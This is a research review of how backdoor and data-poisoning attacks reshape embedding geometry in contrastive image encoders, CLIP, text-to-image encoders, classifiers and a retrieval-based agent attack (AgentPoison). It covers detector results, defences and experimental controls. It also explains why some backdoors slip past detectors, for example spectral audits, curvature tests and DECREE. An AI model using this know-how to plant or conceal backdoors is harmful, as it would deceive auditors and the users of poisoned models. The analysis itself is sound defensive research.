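A defender who can run a suspect model can measure where its embeddings fall and compare them with a clean model's. Researchers have done this for several kinds of backdoor, and some of their findings seem to conflict. Triggered images are unusually crowded in one encoder and unusually isolated in another, and backdoors seem both to loosen and to tighten the clusters inside a classifier. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

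### Damage to prompts without a trigger

Most evaluations of a backdoor look at triggered inputs. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked at ordinary ones. Their main case was the Rickrolling attack, which retrains the text encoder of an image generator so that a trigger in the prompt produces a style or object of the attacker's choice. For each prompt *x*, they computed the drift vector between the two encoders and a drift score:

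$$\Delta f(x) = f_{\mathrm{bd}}(x) - f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x), \qquad \mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x), f_{\mathrm{bd}}(x)\big)$$

Their framework, SEMAD, combines this score with a check on the generated images.

In the style tests, Chen and Zhu used 120 prompts related to the attacker's target, such as "a cat grayscale photo", and 120 control prompts with neutral words such as "photo". None of the 240 prompts contained the trigger. When the target was black-and-white photography, the average drift score was 9.43 times as high for the related prompts as for the controls. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was blurry photography and 1.50 when it was dogs. These are three versions of one attack, so the ratios don't show how widely the effect occurs. A second attack, Nightshade, produced the same ordering, but they show this only in a plot.

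The drift can make images fail to match their prompts. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", the backdoored generator generated a cat in colour, although the attack was supposed to produce black-and-white images. Chen and Zhu scored how well each image matched its prompt with a separate, clean CLIP model. Scores for some black-and-white prompts fell by 0.10 from a usual level of about 0.30, while the controls hardly changed. An average over general prompts would show little of this drop, because few of them specify black-and-white photographs.

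For the dog version, the difference between related and control prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the damage is in the worst cases, but the evidence for this is very weak. At the 5% quantile, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls, but at the 1% quantile it fell slightly more for controls (0.0423) than for dog prompts (0.0415). If each group had 120 prompts, as in the style tests, the 1% quantile depends on one or two prompts.

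### The shape of the drift

Two further measurements describe how drift varies around a prompt. Chen and Zhu take an anchor prompt $x_0$, make *M* small edits to it and compute the local sensitivity. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$g(x_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert \Delta f(x_i) - \Delta f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x_i) - f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x_0)\rVert}$$

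If an attack moved every embedding by the same vector, the sensitivity would be zero. If two prompts were 0.10 apart in the clean encoder and their drift vectors differed by 0.05, the ratio of drift difference to distance would be 0.5. Sensitivity was higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls, so the attack stretched or squeezed that region as well as moving it.

The other measurement, EVR@2, is the share of variation in the neighbours' drift that lies along the top two directions, after subtracting the anchor's drift. This share was also higher near the target. The drift therefore runs along a few directions, and Chen and Zhu connect this with the collapse of triggered embeddings that Chen and colleagues describe for Noisy Alignment.

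But drift in few directions doesn't mean the embeddings have lost dimensions. Suppose a clean encoder produces embeddings (*a*, *b*, *c*). One attack changes them to (*a*, *b*, *c* + 2*a*) and another to (*a*, *b*, 0). In both cases the drift lies entirely along the third axis, so EVR@2 is 100%. The first encoder still uses three dimensions, while the second uses two. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the effective rank of the embeddings themselves.

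### Is the damage a by-product?

When prompts without a trigger produce the wrong style, this is probably a by-product of the attack, because it gains the attacker nothing and makes the backdoor easier to notice. Chen and Zhu suggest that the attack pulls triggered prompts towards the target while another part of the loss keeps ordinary prompts in place, and that the two together distort the region around the target.

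They also tested an attack based on Textual Inversion, which trains the vector for one placeholder word and leaves the rest of the encoder frozen. The attack did little damage to prompts without a trigger, but this was almost guaranteed because a prompt without the placeholder passes through an unchanged encoder.

A better test would repeat Rickrolling with an extra loss term that keeps the embeddings of black-and-white prompts from moving. If the drift disappeared and the ASR stayed high, that would suggest the attack doesn't need the damage. The experiment would also need a harmless control, such as an encoder retrained for just as long on black-and-white captions without a trigger. Chen and Zhu include a harmless retraining run, but they used general captions and prompts, so it doesn't show how far ordinary retraining would move the embeddings near this target.

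### Ordinary birds in a Noisy Alignment encoder

Chen and Zhu applied the same ideas to an image encoder poisoned with Noisy Alignment, using MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. The attacker's target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Clean images of other birds drifted more than unrelated images and slightly more than lorikeet images. The original Noisy Alignment plots contained no ordinary images, so they could not show whether such images drift.

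Chen and Zhu present their results only as plots, and their method favours a gap between birds and controls. Two encoders trained separately can arrange the same images in the same pattern but along different axes, so they first rotated one set of embeddings to match the other. They chose the rotation that best matched the unrelated controls, which makes the controls' drift as small as possible, so some of the gap may come from the fitting. Comparing two clean encoders trained with different seeds in the same way would show how much of the gap the fitting creates.

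In a two-dimensional plot, the bird embeddings also form a narrow band in the poisoned encoder and a diffuse cloud in the clean one. Chen and Zhu call this dimensional collapse, but the plot shows only two of 512 directions. The embeddings might have lost dimensions, or one direction might have become stronger. An effective rank for each group of images, averaged over several seeds, would be much more convincing.

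### A dense cluster inside the target class

A backdoor's effects are easier to measure on triggered images than on ordinary ones. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* compares contrastive attacks with attacks on classifiers trained with labels. It takes 1,000 clean images of the target class, finds each one's nearest neighbours in a mix of clean and poisoned images, and calculates the share of neighbours that are poisoned, which it calls the entanglement ratio.

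For MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio was about 31%, about the same as the share of neighbours that were clean target-class images. With 100 classes and one poisoned group of similar size, choosing neighbours at random would give about 1%. In classifiers trained with labels, poisoned images were not noticeably more common near the target class than images of any other class.

A supervised classifier only has to give triggered images and target-class images the same label, so it can keep them in separate clusters, whereas a contrastive attack has to bring their embeddings together. Image content is unlikely to explain this difference, since most of these attacks, both supervised and contrastive, add the trigger to target-class images.

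They also found that triggered inputs form the tightest group. On a normalised scale, the average distance between two triggered inputs in a SimCLR encoder was 0.0, compared with at least 0.56 for the ten clean classes of CIFAR-10. The zero probably marks the smallest distance in the comparison, not identical embeddings. The triggered set can be both dense and entangled because a tight cluster inside a larger one is close to many of the larger cluster's points.

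The effect also carries over to tasks the attacker didn't choose. When the researchers trained a poisoned SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-100 and built a CIFAR-10 classifier on it, accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. They report that in such transfers the classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class, as one would expect if their embeddings stay close together.

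### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found what looks like the reverse. They trained CLIP on 2.3 million captioned images from the web. Poisoning 0.01% of them with a patch trigger gave an attack success rate of 100%. They scored each training image by its distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048. Poisoned images almost always had larger distances than clean ones, so they appeared to lie in sparse regions.

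Huang and colleagues attribute this to the low poisoning rate. At 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the 16th neighbour of a poisoned image has to be clean, however tightly the poisoned images cluster. Their tests at higher rates can be used to check this explanation. The table gives the AUC for telling poisoned images from clean ones.

| Share of data poisoned | Expected poisoned images per batch | AUC, distance to 16th neighbour | AUC, local dimension |
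|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.012 |

In a controlled test, the distances from poisoned images to their neighbours fell sharply as the number of poisoned images grew. At a poisoning rate of 10%, using the 256th neighbour instead of the 16th raised the AUC from 0.954 to 1.000, as expected if about 205 poisoned images cluster together in each batch.

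A shortage of poisoned neighbours can't fully explain why distance works as a detector, because at a poisoning rate of 5%, each poisoned image has about 100 others in its batch and distance still identifies it perfectly. If these embeddings were as tightly clustered as those of the triggered images in Feng and colleagues' encoder, which have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, each poisoned image's 16th-nearest neighbour would be very close. This CLIP model's poisoned images are probably more spread out, perhaps because their embeddings retain more of the original content.

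The test still doesn't show that poisoned images are more spread out than clean ones. At 5%, the 16th neighbour is among the closest 16% of the other poisoned images, but among the closest 1% of the clean ones. Comparing equal numbers from both groups would remove that difference. The SimCLR measurement doesn't have this problem because it averages over pairs within each group, which is one reason the two results can't be compared directly.

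The last column of the table shows how a measure of dimension can mislead. Local intrinsic dimension describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the nearest *k* neighbours in increasing order, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

An isolated poisoned image can have a high estimated local dimension simply because its neighbours are all about equally far away, and the estimate can drop once a few other poisoned images appear nearby. For example, if an image has 16 neighbours, one at distance 1 and the others at 0.95, the estimate is about 21. If eight are at 0.1 and eight at 1, it is about 0.9. The AUC falls from 0.993 to 0.003 as the poisoning rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, so local dimension is a poor warning sign unless the defender already knows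 the rate.

### A backdoor without an attacker

When Huang and colleagues ran their outlier test on the original, unpoisoned web images, they found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the data, more than the share a deliberate patch attack needed.

They searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image to that caption. The pattern they recovered worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images in their own model and 98.9% in a public model trained on a larger web collection. Two searches with "a photo of great white shark" as the target produced patterns that worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of images. This comparison favours the cake caption because its search started from a cake picture, while the shark searches started from random values. Even so, repeated web images can probably create something close to a backdoor without anyone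 intending it, so a suspicious cluster alone does not prove an attack.

### Neural collapse under attack

Studies of neural collapse face the same problem of deciding which images to group together. In neural collapse, each class gathers tightly around its mean late in training with labels. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* that trojans (backdoors) weaken this collapse. One of their measures, NC1, compares the spread within classes with the spread between class means, so a lower value means stronger collapse.

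On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, NC1, which is higher when collapse is weaker, was 0.16 for a clean classifier and rose to 1.35, 2.25 and 5.06 when 5%, 10% and 20% of the data was poisoned. The paper states that the trojaned model shows weaker collapse in every case, but its own results include exceptions. On CIFAR-100, NC1 was 0.892 for the clean model, 0.917 with 1% poisoning and 0.883 with 5%. On CIFAR-10, NC1 did not differ significantly between clean and trojaned models.

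Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, measured triggered images separately from clean ones and found them more tightly clustered. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1% poisoning, the standard deviation of triggered images from each class was 0.4 to 0.9 times that of clean images from the same class. At a ratio of 0.4, triggered images have 16% of the variance of clean ones. The trigger also moved images from the nine other classes close to the target class. Their average embeddings were 5.1 to 5.9 or slightly more from the target's mean without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 from it with the trigger.

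Both findings can be true of the same model because Gu and colleagues count poisoned training images as members of the target class, which is the label the attacker gave them. Suppose all the clean target images have an embedding of 0 and an equal number of triggered images have an embedding of 2. Each group is perfectly tight, with zero variance, but the combined class has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it looks loose.

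Another result from Gu and colleagues fits this explanation. For the clean traffic-sign classifier, assigning each training image to the class with the nearest mean always matched the classifier's prediction. With 20% poisoning, the two disagreed on 16.8% of images, as might happen if the mean of the target class falls between two clusters. Measuring the target class's clean and triggered images separately would show whether it does.

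### How well detectors work

Detectors designed for labelled data often rely on triggered images being separate from clean ones, so entanglement is a problem for them. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports results for two such detectors on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the training images whose loss drops fastest, and SCAn checks whether a class contains two distinct groups. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each detector found.

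| Detector and trigger | Trained with labels | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| ABL, frequency trigger, 1% of data flagged | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn, frequency trigger, 1% false positives | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| SCAn, patch trigger, 1% false positives | 71.8% | 63.3% |

ABL failed because the contrastive loss fell at about the same rate for poisoned and clean images. SCAn did much worse against SimCLR when the trigger changed the image's frequencies, but only slightly worse when the trigger was a visible patch. Contrastive training therefore doesn't defeat every such detector, and its effect depends partly on the trigger.

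Triggered images in SimCLR were densely clustered, so the researchers removed the densest clusters and retrained the encoder. With 1% poisoning, one setting removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and the new encoder's ASR was 13.3%, close to chance. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, and the ASR was 43.8%. At 5% poisoning, the strict setting found 97.8% of the poisoned images, but the rest were enough to plant the backdoor, with an ASR of 59.8%.

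For CLIP, Huang and colleagues did the opposite and removed images from sparse regions. They discarded the 10% with the highest outlier scores and retrained. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% for the patch trigger, from 78.7% to 9.6% for a photo filter called Nashville, and from 74.7% to 15.0% when the attacker used three triggers with different targets. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than one percentage point in all three cases.

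Poisoned images are so rare that even an excellent detector flags mostly clean ones, which explains the large number of images removed. For the patch attack, finding 95% of the poisoned images with one of the density measures meant flagging 0.25% of the clean ones. In a collection of 2.3 million images, that is about 219 poisoned images and 5,750 clean ones. Many of the discarded images may have been useless anyway, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available".

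The method was less reliable with ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image encoder. When the patch appeared only on images whose captions already named the target, the three best neighbourhood measures had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.71, compared with about 0.97 for ResNet-50. The attack was also much weaker on the transformer, with an ASR of 19% instead of 95%, so there was less of a backdoor to find. Huang and colleagues suggest a defender could clean the data with a ResNet-50 and then train any other encoder on what remains.

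A user who downloads a finished encoder has no training data to filter. Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, examines the encoder instead. It searches for a small patch that makes the embeddings of many different images nearly identical (triggered-set concentration), and treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor.

Against Noisy Alignment, DECREE had an AUC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 but 0.31 on ImageNet-100, according to Chen and colleagues. On ImageNet-100, it therefore tended to score clean encoders as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The attack had a high ASR on that dataset, so the backdoor was present. Its triggered embeddings may have been less tightly clustered, or clean ImageNet-100 encoders may also respond strongly to small patches. The AUC alone can't distinguish these explanations.

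SEMAD is harder to use as a detector because it needs a clean version of the same encoder. A defender may have one if an attacker retrained a public CLIP model, but not if the attacker poisoned the data before the first training run. The defender also has to test prompts near the attacker's target, which is normally secret. Testing many styles and objects would help but would also cause more false alarms.

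### Backdoors that spectral tests can miss

Some audits look for unusually large eigenvalues, on the theory that a backdoor adds one strong direction. Granziol applies this approach to input curvature, which measures how sharply the loss curves as an image's pixels change. In some poisoned classifiers, the leading eigenvector of the curvature matrix looks like the trigger.

The theory treats the network as a kernel regression, which predicts an output for a new image from its similarity to the training images. The attacker adds a tight group of mislabelled poisons. If similarity is $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\ell^2)$, the poison's contribution to the main curvature term is

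$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2$$

where *r* is the distance from the triggered test image to the poisoned training images and Δ*f* is the change that the poison makes to the output. With ℓ = 1 and Δ*f* = 1, the curvature is 0.25 at *r* = 0.5 but only 0.0025 at *r* = 0.05. The output is highest at the poisoned images, and the top of a smooth hill is nearly level. An attack can therefore change the output just as much while leaving a much smaller spectral trace.

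Granziol cites the tight triggered clusters as evidence that real networks meet this condition. The evidence is indirect, because *r* concerns the distance to poisoned training images, while the reported distances are to the clean target class. The image experiments agree better with the theory, since attacks became effective at poisoning rates too low for the trigger to appear in the leading eigenvector.

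The eigenvector that best matches the trigger can also change with the poisoning rate. In one CIFAR-100 test, it was the first eigenvector when 1% of the data was poisoned and the second when 2% was. An auditor who inspected only the first would have seen the match weaken as the poisoning increased.

Audits of the embedding covariance have a related weakness if a backdoor adds variance along a direction that only the attacker knows. Suppose the embeddings have 512 dimensions, with a variance of 1.4 along the secret direction and 1 along every other. With 2,048 random samples, sampling error alone spreads the measured eigenvalues up to about 2.25. For Gaussian data, random matrix theory shows that one stronger direction produces a separate eigenvalue only if its variance exceeds

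$$1 + \sqrt{d/N} = 1 + \sqrt{512/2048} = 1.5$$

The auditor would therefore see nothing unusual in the eigenvalues. The attacker, who knows the direction, could measure the variance along it with a typical error of about 0.03 and easily tell 1.4 from 1.

Increasing the number of samples to 51,200 lowers the threshold to 1.1. But real embeddings already have some directions with far more variance than others, so an extra direction of moderate strength could be hard to recognise even with unlimited data. A model with an ordinary-looking spectrum could therefore still have a backdoor, though not one that produces a large, simple spike.

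### Repairing a model

Gu and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by restoring the symmetry of neural collapse. They replaced a classifier's final layer with fixed weights that point to the corners of a simplex, then retrained the other layers on a small set of clean images. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a patch backdoor, this method reduced the ASR from 95.1% to 2.9% using 5% of the training data. Ordinary retraining on the same images reduced it to 10.0%, with much more variation between runs.

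The advantage was greater on a vision transformer with a more sophisticated backdoor, where ordinary retraining left the ASR at 100% and the new method reduced it to 10.8%. That comparison comes from a single run. The method was less dependable against a photo-filter trigger called Gotham, where the ASR averaged 14.9% with a standard deviation of 20.7 points.

These results don't establish that backdoors work by breaking symmetry. In another test, the attacker trained the classifier with a perfectly symmetric final layer from the start, and the ASR was still 90.7%. This suggests that trojans and neural collapse can coexist, although Gu and colleagues consider the somewhat lower ASR a sign that they are incompatible. The repair also worked on a classifier whose training had stopped as soon as it made no errors on the training data, before neural collapse is strongest.

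All of these classifiers learned from labels. A user of a contrastive encoder could add a symmetric final layer, but that alone wouldn't change the triggered embeddings. Repairing the model would also require retraining the encoder, which users who freeze its weights don't do.

Another possible defence is to penalise the loss's sensitivity to pixels during training, but Granziol found that the effect depends on how long training lasts. With 2% of the data poisoned and the strongest penalty tested, the attack success rate was 6.6% after 90 epochs and 70.7% after 450, while accuracy on clean images rose from 75.2% to 79.1%. Testing only the shorter run would therefore have made the defence look effective.

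A repair that leaves a low ASR may still leave other damage. Some defences for image generators edit the trigger word so that it no longer has an effect. Chen and Zhu argue that this leaves the embeddings of other prompts almost unchanged, so the drift around the target remains. They don't report measurements on a repaired encoder, but the argument is sound if the edit affects only the trigger word. The trigger would then stop working, but a prompt for a black-and-white cat would still produce a colour picture.

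## How to tell deliberate collapse from incidental collapse

Measurements on a backdoored encoder can show that the embeddings of triggered inputs cluster together, but not whether the attacker intended this. "Deliberate" can mean that the attacker's objective rewarded the clustering, that the attack caused it, or that the attack would fail without it. An attack can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

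A published loss function shows what the objective rewards. Noisy Alignment approximates a loss that is lowest when all triggered embeddings point the same way. The loss in AgentPoison, the attack on language-model agents by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), includes a term for the average distance between triggered queries and their common centre. But only experiments can test whether the attack caused the crowding in a particular encoder, and whether a looser cluster would have lowered the ASR.

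The geometry of the embeddings can't prove by itself that a collapse was deliberate. Repeated birthday-cake pictures in ordinary web data gave CLIP something close to a backdoor, although nobody had planted one. An investigator who finds a suspicious cluster in a downloaded encoder would need other evidence of intent, such as the training code or poisoned files.

The four possible relations between collapse and attack give different answers:

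| Explanation | Does the objective reward it? | Did the attack cause it? | Does the attack need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated collapse: ordinary training neglects directions, and the attack makes no use of this | No | No | No |
| Exploited collapse: ordinary training neglects directions, and the attacker takes advantage | No | No | Yes |
| By-product: the attack makes triggered inputs crowd together but would work without it | No | Yes | No |
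| Sought concentration: the attacker's objective rewards crowding | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

The table omits attacks that cause crowding and depend on it but don't include it in their objective. A simple patch attack would be an example if its ASR rose and fell with the tightness of the triggered cluster.

### Clean encoders trained the same way

To show that an attack changed the geometry, researchers need clean encoders that match the attacked ones in everything but the attack. If the collapse is unrelated to the attack, or existed already and the attack exploited it, ordinary images should have about the same effective rank in clean and attacked encoders. If the attack concentrated the embeddings of triggered images, either on purpose or as a by-product, those images should have much less total variance in the attacked encoders than in the clean ones, and the difference should be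 larger than the differences among clean encoders.

Several seeds are necessary because a fragile training recipe can collapse by chance, and the number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the triggered images are more tightly clustered in every attacked encoder than in any clean one. With one encoder of each kind, chance would produce this result half the time. With three of each, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six were attacked, so chance would produce it 5% of the time. With five of each, chance would produce it one time in 252, or 0.4% of the time.

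Researchers also can't reuse an ASR reported in another paper. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reran several attacks on CIFAR-10 in one framework, with 1% of the data poisoned. The simple patch attack had an ASR of about 13% with MoCo v2, compared with 67.6% in Chen and colleagues' paper, and 39% with BYOL, compared with 40.1%. Chen and colleagues used more poisoned images, which might explain the gap for MoCo v2, but then it is odd that the BYOL results agree. On ImageNet-100, the patch attack's ASR was close to chance in the 2026 tests, far below Chen and colleagues' figures.

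Another useful control is a placebo attack, which would put the trigger on the same number of images without linking it to the target class. A similar control would help in the recommender experiments, where Wang and colleagues compared their spectrum-flattening objective with no attack. Their fake users also interact with the items the attacker wants to promote, which could raise the hit ratio even if the spectrum stayed the same.

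A separate table in the same paper includes a rough control, fake users with random interactions. The flattening objective outperformed this control on three of the four contrastive recommenders with the Epinions data, but on only two of the four with the DouBan data. Much of the objective's apparent effect when used alone may therefore come simply from adding fake users.

### Separate measurements for ordinary and triggered inputs

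A researcher who puts ordinary and triggered inputs into one covariance matrix can get almost any answer. Suppose the ordinary embeddings have equal variance in 100 dimensions and a total variance of 1, and every triggered input lands on a single point at distance 1 from the ordinary mean. If a fraction *p* of the inputs carries the trigger, the combined covariance matrix has 99 eigenvalues of $(1-p)/100$ and one of $(1-p)(1/100 + p)$. The participation ratio is then

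$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(1+p)^2}{0.01 + 0.02p + p^2}$$

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Participation ratio of the combined set |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.8 |
| 1% | 99.0 |
| 10% | 55.0 |
| 50% | 8.3 |

The encoder is the same in every row. Its ordinary embeddings have a participation ratio of 100, and its triggered embeddings have no variance.

Measuring ordinary and triggered inputs together can therefore mislead in either direction. At a typical poisoning rate of 0.5%, the complete crowding of triggered inputs barely shows. With equal numbers of ordinary and triggered inputs, a researcher might conclude that the backdoor had destroyed more than 90% of the dimensions, although no ordinary embedding had moved. The entropy-based effective rank falls less, to about 39, but can mislead in the same way.

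If ordinary and triggered inputs each have their own matrix, unrelated or exploited collapse should lower the effective rank for ordinary inputs. By-product or sought concentration should lower the total variance for triggered inputs, and may leave the spectrum for ordinary inputs unchanged. Chen and colleagues plotted only triggered images, and Chen and Zhu plotted only images without the trigger, so neither study provides both spectra for the same encoder.

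### The same trigger on a clean encoder

A trigger can move embeddings even in a clean encoder, as BLTO's triggers apparently did on CIFAR-10. Crowding caused by poisoning should mostly disappear when the same triggered images are passed through a clean encoder. If they crowd just as tightly there, the cause is probably the trigger's own content. Sun and colleagues show that BLTO's triggered images overlap with the target class in a poisoned encoder, but this is evidence of a backdoor only if the overlap is weaker or absent in a clean one.

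Noisy Alignment does better on this check. Chen and colleagues used small coloured patches, and their appendix lists ASRs of 9.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on ImageNet-100 for what appear to be clean SimSiam encoders. These rates are about chance for 10 and 100 classes, so the patches alone don't make images look like the target. A low ASR doesn't rule out crowding elsewhere in the space, so the researchers would also need to measure the variance of triggered embeddings in the clean encoders.

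Text attacks such as AgentPoison don't change the encoder, so the comparison needs a different control, such as a random phrase of the same length. Chen, Xiang and colleagues included random triggers in their retrieval tests. If retrieval differs between the two phrases, the choice of phrase matters, but the cause may be something other than how tightly each phrase clusters queries.

### Poisoning rate and timing

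Researchers can also train encoders at several poisoning rates and measure crowding and ASR at each. Under unrelated or exploited collapse, the ordinary spectrum should not depend on the rate. If poisoning causes the crowding, triggered inputs should generally crowd more tightly as the rate rises. If the ASR reaches its maximum while the cluster is still loose, that is evidence that the attack doesn't need a tight cluster.

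The test images have to stay the same at every rate. In the mixing example, the participation ratio falls from 99.0 to 55.0 as the share of triggered inputs rises from 1% to 10%, even though the encoder doesn't change.

Crowding and success also need separate measures. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) introduced the backdoor z-score, which measures how similar the embeddings of two images are when both carry the patch. The paper compares variants of an attack by this score instead of the ASR because the score varies less between runs. This assumes that crowding and success always go together, but a test of whether an attack needs crowding to succeed can't assume that. An encoder that mapped every patched image to one point far from the target class would have a very high z-score and an ASR near zero.

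Chen and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and found that Noisy Alignment's attack success rate was above 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. They don't report how tightly the triggered images clustered at each rate. This test can't work for search attacks, because inserting more passages doesn't move the existing embeddings. Ten passages may succeed more often than one simply because the attacker has more chances.

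The order of events during training is another clue. If an attack needs a tight cluster, the attack success rate (ASR) should not rise before the cluster forms. If the cluster is a by-product, the ASR may reach its maximum first.

For example, suppose the class directions are perpendicular and a classifier assigns each image to the one along which its embedding has the largest component. After 50 epochs, every triggered embedding has a component of 0.8 along the target direction, and the rest of the embedding, with length 0.6, points in different directions for different images. The ASR is already 100%, although the average cosine between triggered embeddings is only about 0.64. By epoch 300, the component along the target has risen to 0.98 and the average cosine to at least 0.96, but the ASR cannot rise above 100%.

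The published curves don't show whether crowding or attack success comes first, because Chen and colleagues plot the geometry during training for some attacks and the attack success rate (ASR) for others. Even a clear order would be weak evidence that one causes the other, since both could result from the encoder learning to recognise the trigger.

### Keeping the pairs and removing the suppression

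Researchers could test whether Noisy Alignment depends on suppressing host features by changing the host images while keeping the number of trigger-target pairs fixed. They would train one group of encoders with the trigger on unrelated images and another with the trigger on images of the target class, where there is nothing to suppress.

If suppression tightens the triggered cluster but isn't necessary for the attack, encoders trained with target-class hosts should have looser triggered clusters and a similar attack success rate. If the attack does need suppression, their success rate should also be lower. If the collapse is unrelated to the attack, the effective rank of ordinary images' embeddings should not differ between the encoders.

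The CLIP experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this design because the captions fix the target, but a stronger response to the trigger would explain its result as well as suppression of the host's features would. Measuring the embeddings before rescaling could distinguish the two explanations. A classifier that identifies the host from $v_\perp$ alone should lose accuracy if training suppressed the host's features, but not if it only strengthened the response to the trigger.

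### Changing the geometry directly

The most informative tests would change the crowding itself and then measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. A limited search found no study that adds a whitening, decorrelation or orthogonality penalty to poisoned contrastive training and reports the ASR. The search may have missed some, particularly tests on Barlow Twins or VICReg, whose ordinary losses already discourage correlated coordinates.

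A standard anti-collapse penalty could show whether an attack depends on ordinary collapse, but it would not test the concentration of triggered inputs, because it acts on the whole batch, which contains very few poisoned images. In the mixing example, the participation ratio at a poisoning rate of 0.5% is 99.8 out of a possible 100, so the penalty would have almost nothing to correct even though the triggered inputs had concentrated completely. To test the triggered set, researchers would have to apply the penalty to triggered images alone.

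Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, use an orthogonality penalty in a detector's search, not in training. They start with a linear classifier whose weights for each class are a combination of that class's training examples. If the detector searches only directions orthogonal to those examples, the highest score it can find for a clean class is zero. A poisoned example adds another component to the target class's weights, so the detector can still find a positive score for that class. The method may be less useful for contrastive encoders, because a successful attack can leave triggered embeddings with only a small component orthogonal to the target.

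Whitening the embeddings after training is a poor substitute for a penalty during training. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance. Seddik and Seddik prove that in their classifier model, whitening the inputs leaves clean accuracy and the ASR unchanged, because the classifier's weights can undo the rescaling. Suppose embeddings have variance 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. Whitening multiplies the second coordinate by 100 and raises the participation ratio from about 1 to 2, but a classifier that divides its second weight by 100 makes the same predictions. An unchanged ASR is therefore not evidence about whether the collapse mattered. This equivalence doesn't hold if training penalises large weights or the user compares embeddings by cosine.

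Researchers could also edit saved embeddings, which requires no retraining. Write *v* for the embedding of a triggered image and *f(x)* for the embedding of the same image without the trigger. The edited embedding

$$\tilde v = (v^{\top}u)\,u + (I - uu^{\top})\,f(x)$$

keeps the triggered image's component along the target direction and restores the host's own orthogonal part. If the classifier still outputs the target class, it doesn't need the suppression.

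This edit has to come before any rescaling. Suppose a triggered panda has the embedding (3, 0.6) in the truck and panda coordinates, and the clean panda has (0.1, 1). Replacing the triggered embedding's panda coordinate with the clean one gives (3, 1), which a classifier that picks the larger coordinate still labels "truck". If a researcher first rescales the triggered embedding to length one, it becomes (0.98, 0.20), and the same edit gives (0.98, 1), which the classifier labels "panda". The encoder may also never produce the edited vectors, so the test shows how the classifier's label depends on the embedding, not how training would have turned out.

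Another option is to remove a direction. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimate a backdoor direction from the average features of clean and triggered images:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{trig}} - \mu_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\mathrm{trig}} - \mu_{\mathrm{clean}} \rVert}$$

In a contrastive encoder, this direction would probably point largely towards the target class. Removing it could lower the attack success rate simply because the classifier could no longer recognise that class, so researchers should also remove a random direction and another class's direction for comparison.

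A low ASR after such an edit might also mean only that the original trigger has stopped working. Abad and colleagues found that, in classifiers trained with labels, other patterns could still have ASRs above 90% after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) analyses a related repair that corrects a classifier's internal activations for triggered inputs. If such a repair changes both the mean and the spread, we can't tell from a drop in the ASR which change mattered.

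Researchers can also remove the concentration term from the attacker's objective, as the MemPoison paper does. Chen, Xiang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on AgentPoison. In the table, retrieval is the share of triggered queries for which every retrieved entry was poisoned, and final success is the share for which the agent's actions caused the harm the attacker wanted.

| Agent | Retrieval, full objective | Retrieval, no compactness term | Final success, full objective | Final success, no compactness term |
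|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 80.0% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Question answering | 65.5% | 38.6% | 58.6% | 47.0% |
| Health records | 98.9% | 82.0% | 58.3% | 59.0% |

Retrieval fell by 17 to 27 points without the term, but final success barely changed for two of the three agents. An attacker can therefore seek concentration even when the final result doesn't depend on it.

However, the final figures are hard to interpret. One competing attack achieved full retrieval for only 9.4% of the health-record queries but had a final success rate of 45.8%, so an attack can succeed without every retrieved entry being poisoned. The ablation table also doesn't report how much the clusters loosened, so the drop in retrieval shows that the term helped, but not how tight the cluster has to be.

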